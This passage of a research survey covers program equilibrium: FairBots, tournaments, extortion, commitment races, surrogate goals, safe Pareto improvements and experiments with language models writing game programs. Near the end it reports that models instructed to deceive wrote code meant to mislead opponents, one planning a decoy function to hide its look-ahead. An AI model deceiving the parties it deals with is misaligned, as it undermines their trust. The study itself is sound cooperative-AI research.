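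With these values, the programs are on the same step at least half the time, because half the numbers below 0.1 are also below 0.05. The mismatch is harmless if the agreement is to cooperate on every step. Oesterheld told Filan that it is hard to make sense of a repeated game where each player has a separate cutoff, but that slightly different values of ε don't immediately break everything.

### Different random sequences

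Filan also asked what would happen if the players used different public sources of random numbers. Oesterheld first answered that the programs would halt when both sequences signaled a stop at the same step. At ε = 0.1, that would take 100 steps on average instead of 10.

He later inserted a correction into the 2026 transcript. Each program runs all its simulations on its own sequence, so it halts as usual and reconstructs a consistent repeated game. But the two programs reconstruct different games and their actual actions are uncorrelated, so the players are back in the case of private randomness.

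### What does "robust" mean?

When Oesterheld and his coauthors presented their work at AAAI, an AI conference, a game theorist told them he found it strange that they had no formal definition of robustness. Nash equilibrium can't serve as that definition, because two CliqueBots form an equilibrium and so do two FairBots.

Cooper and colleagues offer a principle rather than a definition: treat programs alike if they act alike. Oesterheld calls this behaviourism. Decision theorists have a similar idea of a fair test. Punching everyone who uses a particular decision theory, whatever they choose, doesn't test whether the theory gives good advice.

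Whether two programs act alike depends on which opponents one uses to compare them. Filan points out that two versions of CliqueBot can express the same rule in different words, yet behave differently because each cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own. Two FairBots that differ by one space also behave differently against an opponent that counts spaces.

Filan suggests comparing programs only against impartial opponents, but then "impartial" needs a definition too. One attempt to address this is Cooper and colleagues' definition of simulationist programs, which builds up recursively from programs that ignore their opponents.

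Behaviourism also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since DefectBot satisfies it by treating everyone alike. DUPOC violates it because it cooperates with a readable cooperator and defects against an unreadable one. Filan would also like programs to work well with a broad range of others, and to fail mildly when they fail.

### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot to get 4 instead of 3, while FairBots of both kinds cooperate with it.

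Filan thinks it would be sad to miss the extra point. He argues that most things in the world, such as a water bottle, aren't agents and don't respond to how anyone treats them. He adds that people submit careless programs to real tournaments, and that a good program should exploit them.

Oesterheld replies that CooperateBot might be the first program in a randomized hierarchy, where each later program checks how its opponent treats the one before it. A new calculation shows when this deters opponents from exploiting CooperateBot. Suppose the player picks the first program with probability ε, the second with probability ε(1 − ε), and so on. An opponent that defects only against CooperateBot gains 1 when it meets the first program and loses 3 when it meets the second, which happens 1 − ε times as often. It gains overall only if ε is above 2/3, the same limit as for the ε-grounded FairBot.

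At ε = 0.1, this opponent averages 2.83 instead of 3. PrudentBot averages 1.3, no more than DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the second program defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot then defects against the second program, which makes the third defect against PrudentBot, and so on through the whole hierarchy.

The value of exploiting CooperateBot depends on who submits it. If a share s of all CooperateBots come from such hierarchies, defecting against one gains 1 and loses 3(1 − ε)s on average. At ε = 0.1, exploitation is worthwhile if s is below about 37%. This is the same threshold as for ρ, because the hierarchy in effect punishes exploitation with probability s.

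Oesterheld agrees that a program should mostly exploit CooperateBots in tournaments. He guesses that perhaps 30% of entries there do nothing useful. A program that could check who wrote its opponent could be more careful against programs written by experts. Filan worries that such checks, by complicating a program, would make it harder for others to prove things about it.

It is also hard to write a program that exploits only those opponents that would still cooperate if it defected. PrudentBot checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, which isn't the same thing. A proof-based program could search for a proof of "if I defect, my opponent cooperates" and defect if it found one. Oesterheld suspects that this would cause trouble between two copies, because each might have to prove that the other's search fails. A simulation-based program would have to run the opponent against a version of itself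 that defects, and it isn't clear what that version should be. FairBot could have a special rule for opponents that never read the other program's code, but Oesterheld finds such rules "hacky".

### What happened in tournaments

Public tournaments show what other programs people submit, though they haven't systematically tested Oesterheld's four designs against one another. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot tournament on the forum LessWrong. The sample entry in the announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, is the second program in Oesterheld's hierarchy. It cooperates only with programs that cooperate with one particular CooperateBot, so entrants had some reason to fear that opponents would check for this.

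According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, 21 programs entered. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and acted at random, with Sy's defecting 80% of the time.

Luck had a large effect, because each pair played only once. Three entrants submitted identical CooperateBots, which scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter then ran the tournament another 100 times. Quinn's program came first with an average score of 37.08, followed by selbram's with 36.15 and Sy's with 34.95.

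Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBot and defected against everyone else. Selbram's program defected in every match of the original run, but some opponents cooperated with it. One did so because Selbram's code contained the word "quine", which means a program that prints its own text. Selbram's program may be the one Oesterheld remembered as a winner that defected and contained other programs' trigger words. Selbram had expected many more programs that copy their opponents, and more mutual cooperation.

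Some entrants had worried about CooperateBot for the reason Oesterheld gives. One started with a version of PrudentBot but removed the rule for exploiting CooperateBot, because the rule would have made other programs defect. The entrant later thought this had been a mistake, because three CooperateBots were entered. Another entrant had their program cooperate with CooperateBot, hoping to trick programs that check for this.

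In a 2014 tournament, eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds and could simulate one another. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first. Both simulated future rounds to work out whether an opponent would punish defection, which is close to the test Filan wants. The most elaborate entry, at almost 500 lines, always defected against a copy of itself.

The prediction-market site Manifold hosted another repeated tournament, for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. The results appear in Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*. Of 62 submissions, 20 never competed, mostly because of errors or broken rules. Among the others were:

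| Program | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Multicore's (1st) | 85 |
| Benjamin Cosman's (2nd) | 80 |
| Daniel Filan's (3rd) | 76 |
| Tit for tat (10th) | 66 |
| DefectBot (26th) | 57 |
| CooperateBot (last) | 42 |

If every program had always cooperated, each would have scored 84. Multicore's program simulated the opponent's next move and its responses to two defections in a row. If the opponent would cooperate at first and then punish both defections, the program played tit for tat; otherwise it defected. This strategy exploited CooperateBots while preserving cooperation with tit for tat. Some opponents could detect the tournament's standard simulation function, so Multicore wrote a substitute that they couldn't distinguish from a real match.

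A few programs cooperated only with particular entries, which they recognized by ID number. Four of these favoured Multicore's program, though Multicore hadn't arranged it. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without the points from these programs. Filan told Oesterheld he realized too late that he could have submitted two programs that cooperated only with his third.

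Such alliances depend on their members submitting the programs they agreed to submit. The rules of *The Darwin Game* (2020), another contest between programs, encouraged entrants to coordinate. One group agreed to submit clones, but an entrant reported betraying the group by submitting a program called MimicBot instead.

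## Can programs make threats, and can others resist them?

Retaliation can protect mutual cooperation, but it can also enforce an unfair deal. In Oesterheld's earlier example, the threat of permanent defection keeps one player cooperating all the time even though the other cooperates only 60% of the time.

Folk theorems allow so many equilibria that players also have to work out which one to play. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, call this the equilibrium selection problem. Two players who aim for different equilibria can end up with a result neither wanted.

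### An extorter meets FairBot

A program that simulates its opponent can make the same threat:

```
Extorter(opponent):
    with probability 1 − ε:
        if opponent(Extorter) = Defect:
            return Defect
    return Cooperate with probability 0.6, otherwise Defect
```

The payoffs below are new calculations for the standard Prisoner's Dilemma with ε = 0.05. If the opponent cooperates with probability x, the extorter cooperates with probability 0.6(0.05 + 0.95x). The average payoffs are then

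$$\text{extorter: } 0.97 + 2.43x, \qquad \text{opponent: } 1.09 + 0.71x.$$

The opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it 1.8 and the extorter 3.4. If it always defects, it gets 1.09. For each point the opponent gains by cooperating more, the extorter gains about 3.4 points. A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* mentions zero-determinant strategies, which are similar strategies for repeated games. Some of them make full cooperation the opponent's best reply but still leave the opponent with the lower payoff.

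The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't give in, because it copies the defections it sees. Let e and f be the probabilities that the extorter and FairBot cooperate. Then

$$e = 0.6(0.05 + 0.95f), \qquad f = 0.05 + 0.95e,$$

so e is about 0.128 and f about 0.171. The extorter averages 1.39 and FairBot 1.21. Cooperation is rare because the extorter introduces new defections throughout the chain of simulations, and both programs pass on any defection they see.

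The extorter gets more than FairBot but much less than the 3 it would have gotten by cooperating. FairBot's owner also gets less by resisting than the 1.8 it would have gotten by giving in.

CooperateBot gives in to the extorter, but the two programs don't form an equilibrium, because the extorter's owner could get 4 by submitting DefectBot instead. For the unfair deal to be an equilibrium, the victim's program must also punish its opponent if it cooperates less than 60% of the time. Tennenholtz's programs do this by comparing program texts.

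### Who commits first

The table gives the payoffs for each pair of programs, with the row player's first:

| | FairBot | CooperateBot | Extorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.21, 1.39 |
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.8, 3.4 |
| **Extorter** | 1.39, 1.21 | 3.4, 1.8 | 1.14, 1.14 |

Each player would like to commit first, whether to extort or to resist. If the first player submits the extorter and the second reads it before choosing, the second player's best reply is to give in. If the first player submits FairBot instead, the second player's best reply is to cooperate rather than extort.

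Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, discusses this incentive for consequentialists, his term for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether its current options result from someone's past malice, so it gives in to an irrevocable threat if it expects resisting to be worse. According to Kokotajlo, these agents may want to commit as soon as possible, but the results can be disastrous if they commit too soon.

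One danger is that both players commit before either can see the other's commitment. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. This could happen if verifying a commitment takes time.

The standard program game has this problem in its purest form because the players submit their programs simultaneously, so neither can change their program after reading the other's. A player who expects the opponent to submit either CooperateBot or FairBot gains by extorting if the chance of CooperateBot is above about 80%. If both players are that confident and both extort, each gets 1.14.

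An April 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an agent could avoid the other side's influence by committing before simulating that side. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw and now hopes only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a slower alternative, in which players take turns verifiably giving up some of their options. Each continues only because the other does too, as in nuclear disarmament. Deciding whether such a process can succeed is NP-hard in general. But if players can also remove the option to randomize, they can always reach cooperation, by a kind of folk theorem. With software, they could do this by alternately committing lines of code that rule out particular randomized strategies.

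### Refusing at random

Yudkowsky's rule for dividing money, described earlier, deters unfair demands without always refusing them. Suppose two programs are splitting 10, and 5 each is fair. The responder accepts a demand for any amount d above 5 with probability just under 5/d, so it accepts a demand for 8 with probability just under 5/8. A program that demands more than 5 therefore averages slightly less than 5, which is worse than it would do by demanding 5.

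The responder's cost grows with the demand:

| Demand | Chance of accepting | Responder's average | Average amount lost to refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 4.44 |

When an opponent demands 8, a responder who always gives in gets 2, one who randomizes averages 1.25, and one who always refuses gets nothing. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* points out that always refusing less than half would deter a rational opponent just as well. Randomizing is better than always refusing only against opponents who make the demand anyway, because of a mistake, a different idea of fairness or an earlier commitment.

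The chance of accepting a demand for d should fall slightly faster than 5/d, so that a demand for 8 has a lower expected payoff than a demand for 7. Otherwise the demander has no reason to prefer a fair split. A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness* warns about "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for the other player when their own payoff is the same. Even a small penalty for greater unfairness deters them.

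Some simpler rules refuse far too often. A commenter on Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) suggests accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. A demand for 5 out of 10 is then the most profitable, but the responder accepts a demand for 8 only 20% of the time and averages 0.4 from it. Samin replies that Yudkowsky's rule accepts as often as it can without making unfair demands profitable.

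The same idea works against the extorter. A program that cooperates with it 83.5% of the time holds the extorter's average payoff just below 3 and gets about 1.68, compared with 1.21 for FairBot and 1.8 for giving in. In general, leaving out ε, the program should cooperate with probability just under 2/(3 − c) against an extorter that offers to cooperate a fraction c of the time. If c is 1, the deal is fair and the program should cooperate fully. But the program needs the value of c or an estimate of it, whereas FairBot only has to copy the behavior it observes.

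In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggests a similar response to opponents who define cooperation in their own favour. A program could stay somewhat cooperative but punish the bias enough that the opponent doesn't gain from it.

### Why the coin must be unpredictable

Suppose the demander can predict when the responder will refuse. It can then demand 8 when the responder is going to accept and 5 otherwise. The responder never has to refuse, and the averages are

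$$\tfrac{5}{8}\cdot 8 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 5 = 6.875 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{5}{8}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 5 = 3.125.$$

The demander could do this if the responder's program contained the seed of its random number generator, or if pure-strategy simulation revealed the program's exact response. Mixed-strategy simulation is harmless here because it reveals only the 5/8 probability. Shared random numbers would also reveal the response, so the responder needs private ones, but correlated π-bots may punish it for using them.

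A private coin creates a different problem, because others can't tell whether anyone tossed it. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes telling their employer in advance that the chance of staying in the job would be 100% after the best performance rating, 90% after an average one and 50% after the worst. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a ten-sided die in private, got a 6 and stayed. The employee had offered to make the roll checkable by publishing a hash of a random seed (a value computed from the seed that doesn't reveal it), but the employer didn't think this was necessary.

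Giving the demander a second chance to make an offer has the same effect as a predictable coin. If the responder will accept an even split after refusing a demand for 8, the demander can always start with 8 and fall back to 5 if refused, which again averages 6.875. Samin suggests rejecting every early offer, explaining the rule, and randomizing only on the final offer. A commenter objects that people sometimes have honest reasons to return with a better offer, such as discovering that their alternatives are worse than they thought. No one in the discussion gives a rule that accepts these offers without also rewarding people who were just testing how much they could get.

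How much an agent loses by refusing threats at random also depends on how much carrying out the threat hurts the threatener. Samin's example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who has committed to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. The other driver can swerve 97% of the time and still hold the first driver's average to 1.85, below the fair payoff of 2. If the first driver got −1 from a crash instead, the other driver would have to refuse to swerve more than half the time to keep that average at 1.85.

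If the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat, random refusal doesn't deter it at all. A commenter gives the example of a bank that repossesses a house when the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank isn't threatening the owner in Samin's sense, because it would do this for its own benefit anyway.

### What counts as fair?

Random refusal requires some idea of a fair split. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness* assumes "a magical solution" to the problem of finding one. Equal shares are an obvious choice when the players are splitting money. But game theorists measure payoffs on scales that they can stretch or shift separately for each player without changing anyone's preferences, so equal numbers have no special meaning. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalizes the proposal, also takes fairness as given, assigning each player a "fair set" of outcomes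 in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

Sincere disagreement about what is fair therefore lowers both agents' payoffs. In the earlier four-round example, one agent considers 12 each fair, and the other wants 11 for the first and 13 for itself. Yudkowsky's method might give them 10 and 11. Stuart Armstrong replied that each agent should instead receive what the other considers fair for them, which gives 11 and 12.

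Under Armstrong's rule, players can't gain by exaggerating their own fair share, because a player's opinion of what is fair affects only the other's payoff. But this also means a player can threaten to lower the other's payoff without lowering their own. Armstrong answers that all such systems have this weakness. Even if a coin toss chose one player to decide everything, each could promise to treat the other more kindly if chosen, in return for the same promise.

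The ROSE value, a bargaining rule from 2022, is meant to give a fair split that threats can't change. Suppose Alice and Bob can earn 10 together and nothing separately, and Bob then gets a button that takes 6 from Alice at no cost to him. An older rule, the cooperative-competitive value, starts from the payoffs they would get if each tried to finish as far ahead of the other as possible, which here are −6 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Agreement raises their total from −6 to 10, and the rule splits this gain of 16 evenly, so Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 8. Bob would get even more if the button did more damage.

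Under the ROSE value, they get 5 each, with or without the button. The rule averages the results of letting each player in turn take the initiative and claim the available gains. A button that destroys someone else's payoff without lowering its owner's can't affect the split, so nobody has a reason to build one.

The protection is weaker against threats that the threatener would benefit from carrying out. If Bob has an action that raises his payoff by 10 and lowers Alice's by 100, she may still have to pay him about 10 not to take it. Some people consider this reasonable, since Bob gives up something of value. A deeper difficulty is that a conditional threat can look much like a conditional bonus, because in both cases one player pays the other for choosing certain actions.

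Games in which players can't pay each other may also have several ROSE solutions, so the players have to bargain over which to use. They could apply the rule repeatedly to this negotiation, with less at stake each time, but an obstinate player could still threaten to ruin the whole agreement over a small remaining difference. Even a unique solution wouldn't tell a program how to treat an opponent who follows another rule, so the program would still need something like random refusal.

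### Programs that ignore threats

Samin argues that nobody gains by threatening an agent who refuses often enough, even by committing first. If someone has already committed to offering 4 out of 10, the responder should accept with the same probability as it would without the commitment. A sensible opponent who foresees this never makes the commitment. A responder who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should not give in.

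This argument relies on logical decision theory, a family of proposals in which an agent chooses a general policy and considers how others will predict it. One commenter asks whether anyone has formalized a version that implies Samin's results, and another recalls Yudkowsky calling this an open problem about a year earlier.

The first commenter also asks what such an agent should do about a boulder rolling towards its car. The agent should obviously swerve, but that gives opponents an incentive to behave like boulders. Samin replies that the agent should swerve for natural boulders, but not for boulders that somebody created, or turned themselves into, to influence it. A program would then need to know why its opponent is inflexible, and the opponent's code may not show this. A similar problem arises when a program meets CooperateBot, which could be a careless entry or part of a strategy.

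Another commenter objects that threateners can use the same argument. A target wants to ignore threats so that threateners stop making them, and a threatener likewise wants to ignore resistance so that targets stop resisting. Both want a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, and the argument doesn't show why the target should win. Targets might gain an advantage by cooperating with one another, but the commenter thinks other factors could favour threateners.

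*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* makes a related objection in a reply to Samin. A threatener who knows that the target will resist won't make the threat, but the threatener might have committed earlier, expecting a different policy. The extorter's owner makes this mistake when they put the chance of facing CooperateBot above 80% and the extorter then meets FairBot. FairBot's resistance may discourage future extorters who know about it, but both players have already lost in this game.

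### Making conflict less costly

Other proposals accept that players will sometimes make incompatible demands, and try to limit the damage. One is for a player to adopt a surrogate goal. Suppose Alice begins to treat the deletion of a worthless file as if it were as bad as a fire in her house. Bob, who wants her money, can now threaten to delete the file instead of burning down the house, and she is just as likely to pay. If deleting the file is also slightly easier for him than arson, he prefers the new threat. When Alice refuses to pay, she then loses only the file.

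According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. That post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, considers a case in which Bob thinks Alice's new goal is a ruse and threatens the house instead. Alice still cares about the house and responds as she would have without the surrogate goal, so she is no worse off. If she were only pretending to care about the file, Bob might see through the pretense.

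Oesterheld and Conitzer later generalized the idea to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how players bargain that leave every player at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two parties about to fight over territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, giving each side the same chance of winning the territory as it would have had in a war while sparing both the harm of fighting.

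In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build safe Pareto improvements from programs that read each other's code. Their example is a game in which two AI assistants each pick one of three time slots for a meeting. If both pick slot 1, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each player 1. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0.

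Suppose player 1 expects player 2's program to choose slot 1 against a program that always chooses slot 1, and slot 2 otherwise. Player 1's best reply is then to submit a program that always chooses slot 1. If player 2 reasons the same way about player 1 and submits a program that always chooses slot 2, they never meet and both get 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution is to put each program inside a renegotiation program, which works in three steps:

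1. It checks whether the opponent also renegotiates. If not, it runs its original program as usual.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If both players' renegotiation rules replace that outcome with the same better one, it plays its part in the better outcome. Otherwise it does what its original program would have done.

If both rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that every player should be willing to use *some* renegotiation program if they are certain that opponents won't punish them for it. The proof also assumes that players renegotiate when doing so makes no difference to their expected payoff.

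Players still have to agree on which improvement to make, so in a more flexible version each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes, and a fixed rule picks an efficient one from the overlap. Suppose player 1 accepts (3, 1) and any outcome that is no better for either player, and player 2 does the same with (1, 3). The best outcome they both accept is (1, 1). Each set can depend on the opponent's, so player 1 can accept (1, 1) when player 2 rejects (3, 1) and still get 3 when player 2 accepts it.

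Under similar assumptions about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players are willing to renegotiate far enough to guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, even if they disagree about what is fair. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting game, that lowest payoff is 1.

The guarantee helps when conflict is worse than giving in completely, as in a war or a car crash. It doesn't help when two players split 10, because an efficient outcome can leave one of them with nothing. Nor does it help in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating with a defector is efficient and gives a player 0, while DefectBot always gets at least 1.

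### Can safer conflict encourage threats?

Renegotiation could still give the extorter and FairBot more than the 1.39 and 1.21 they get against each other, but whether it encourages extortion depends on the outcome they switch to. If they switched to the extorter's preferred deal of 3.4 and 1.8, the extorter's owner would always do better by extorting than by playing fair, which yields 3. If they instead agreed to cooperate 95% of the time each, each would average 2.9. Both would gain, but the extorter's owner would still get less than by playing fair.

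But extortion would also become less risky. By a new calculation, it was originally worthwhile only if the chance of meeting CooperateBot rather than FairBot was above 80%. With the improvement, a failed attempt loses only 0.1 and a successful one still gains 0.4, so extortion is worthwhile if that chance is above 20%. The improvement would help players whose programs have already clashed, but it would also give players a reason to choose more aggressive programs.

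*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* compares this problem to moral hazard, where people take more risks because they have insurance. It expects players to accept an improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, and it considers two versions of this condition. The weaker version is that a player's demands don't depend on whether the opponent actually takes part. DiGiovanni and colleagues' basic renegotiation programs meet it, because their original programs set the demands first. The stronger version is that the demands also don't depend on whether the player *expects* the opponent to take part. The extorter's owner would violate the stronger version if they chose to extort at a 50% chance of meeting CooperateBot only because they thought FairBot would probably renegotiate.

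Whether players need the stronger condition is an open question. Oesterheld also points out what he calls a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. An improvement on how players would have bargained by default isn't necessarily better than every other instruction they could have given. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by allowing any original program. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

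The agenda suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If Alice already cares about the file when she decides how much to demand, she has a reason to avoid provoking threats against it. If she sets her demands first, knowing that any retaliation will target only a file she doesn't yet care about, she has little reason to demand less.

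## How well do language models write and read such programs?

People designed almost all the programs described so far, but language models can write them too. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports what seem to be the first experiments on how well they read and write such programs. The experiments tested two skills: predicting what a program will do from its code, and writing a program to face an opponent whose code is visible.

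### Predicting cooperation from code

The reading test, called SPARC, uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. They average 76 lines, and 85 of them use random numbers. The model reads one strategy and predicts whether that strategy will cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop models from recognizing famous strategies, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also made versions that have no comments and use meaningless strings in place of every name.

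| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, reasoning first | Meaningless names, reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| o4-mini (always reasons first) | — | 87.6% | 84.2% |

The best models are right about seven times in eight and lose only a few points without the names.

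The models did significantly worse on strategies that use random numbers. The test may account for part of this, because its correct answers seem to come from a single run of each strategy. A strategy that cooperates with probability 95% in each round will cooperate ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so even a reader who understood it perfectly would mispredict a ten-round run in 40% of cases.

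SPARC also provides little evidence about whether models can recognize a threat. Tit for tat and CooperateBot both cooperate ten times against a constant cooperator, so "yes" is correct for both, although only tit for tat retaliates against defection. A player deciding whether to defect would need to tell them apart.

### Writing programs for repeated matches

In the main writing experiments, two copies of Kimi K2 each write a Python program, and the programs play 10 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both programs score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. During the match, each program receives the opponent's current source code and the moves so far. After the match, each copy of the model sees the other's code and the results, then writes a new program. A run has ten matches, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did ten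 runs.

The models received one of three instructions: maximize your score, maximize it cooperatively and without deception, or maximize it using deception where that helps. The experiments also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for each coin they collect, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

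In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, their programs mostly grew more complex. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each program by comparing it with the opponent's previous one. Models with the cooperative instruction mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Those with the deceptive instruction tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code whose main purpose was to mislead. They still didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

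Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also measured how much each program's decisions depended on the opponent's source code. This dependence was greatest in the first match and then fell sharply. Yet GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as independent of the opponent's previous program. The models were reading the opponent's code between matches, but the programs they wrote mostly responded to moves.

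That makes sense in a 10-round match, because a program can see whether its opponent defected in earlier rounds and doesn't need to simulate it. But it also means that the experiments hardly test the cooperation that program equilibrium makes possible in a single round with no history. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe no program that ran its opponent's code, used a grounding probability or retaliated at random, although the models were allowed to use random numbers.

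In the Coin Game, a model with the deceptive instruction came closest to simulation. Its opponent followed a fixed greedy rule. The opponent's program did inspect the other program's text, but only for a sign that it measured distances across the edges of the grid, and this check had no strategic value. The model copied the greedy rule into its own program, which used it to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best immediate result. No regress could start, because the copied rule doesn't simulate anyone. The prediction would fail if the opponent had changed its program since the last match.

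The model's written plan was to hide this look-ahead behind a decoy function that resembled a simple greedy rule. The finished program had no decoy, so an opponent could easily find the look-ahead.

### Searching the opponent's text for patterns

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, and suggested looking for patterns in the opponent's text, such as how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear. In each of ten runs, two independently written programs played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

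Two CliqueBots with different spacing would never have cooperated. But the text analysis may not explain the cooperation, because the prompt also advised the model to consider cooperating at first and to fall back on something like tit for tat when the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that did only this would cooperate every time. The experiment also didn't include an opponent that contained the right words but defected anyway, as Oesterheld recalls the winner of an early human tournament doing.

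### Which instructions survive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs from games between Kimi K2 agents to simulate a population in which instructions that earned above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximizers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable.

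They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the approximation is loose because each instruction was tested against only two others, and the same model carried out all of them.

### Agents that are networks

Kimi K2 is itself a program, but showing an opponent its parameters would be of little use, for reasons given by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. A neural network's parameters are millions of numbers with no readable structure, different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour, and feeding one network's parameters into another would take a prohibitive amount of computation. In their method, a language model instead writes readable code in response to the opponent's code, and revises it using the resulting scores and error reports. This worked in simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task,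 where punishment matters much less than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, set the reading problem aside and study what learning would do if each agent's behaviour did depend on the other's parameters. In their simplest model, player 1 chooses a number θ₁ between −5 and 5, player 2 chooses θ₂, and player 1 cooperates with probability

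$$p_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \gamma\,\theta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Player 2's formula is the same with the numbers swapped. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 1/2. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number.

Each player learns by repeatedly adjusting its own number in the direction that raises its own payoff. Suppose both numbers start at 0 in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. If player 1 raises θ₁ slightly, its own probability of cooperating rises by a small amount x, which lowers its payoff by x. Player 2's probability of cooperating rises by γx, which raises player 1's payoff by 3γx. So learning moves towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3 and towards defection if it is below. The lowest retaliation probability that deters a defector is also 1/3, for the same reason.

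For other symmetric games with two actions, Todorov and colleagues prove that the threshold is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{T+P-R-S}{R+T-P-S},$$

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being exploited. The formula assumes a positive denominator and players who start near 0. With the payoffs Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used, it gives 3/7. In simulations of four games, with 20 random starts for each value of γ, the switch to cooperation came close to the predicted thresholds.

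But players can learn to cooperate without reaching an equilibrium. At γ = 0.7, which is above 3/7, learning leads towards cooperation, where both numbers are 5 and each player gets about 3. If one player jumped to −5, it would cooperate only 18% of the time while the other still cooperated 82% of the time, and it would get about 3.9. A learner that takes small steps doesn't discover this jump.

At γ = 1.5, the cooperative outcome is an equilibrium, but partly because players in this model can't freely defect. A player who switches to −5 against an opponent at 5 still cooperates 92% of the time, because the opponent's number affects its behaviour more than its own does. Its payoff is about 0.3, whereas in an ordinary program game it could submit DefectBot and guarantee itself at least 1.

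Todorov and colleagues also replace the formula with a small neural network. The threshold then applies to the network's sensitivity to the other player's number divided by its sensitivity to its own. When learning could change these sensitivities too, players who started with a ratio of 1.5 reached high payoffs, while players who started with both sensitivities at zero didn't reliably learn to cooperate. So trained agents might fail to learn conditional cooperation even if they are capable of it. The networks in Oesterheld and Treutlein's similarity experiments had the same difficulty without pretraining.

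This gives designers of trained agents a quantity to aim for, but only under the strong assumptions that each agent has full access to the other's parameters and that a single number summarizes how cooperative those parameters are. Nobody knows how to extract such a number from a large language model.

### Prompts as programs

Others can easily read a language-model agent's prompt. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggests treating "I prompt a particular language model" as the program. The opponent may know the prompt but not the model's weights (its parameters), or may have the weights but be unable to learn much from them. Either way, it can understand only part of the program, because the prompt states a rule and the weights determine how the agent applies it. This is another case of the partial transparency that Duclaux and colleagues studied with short programs.

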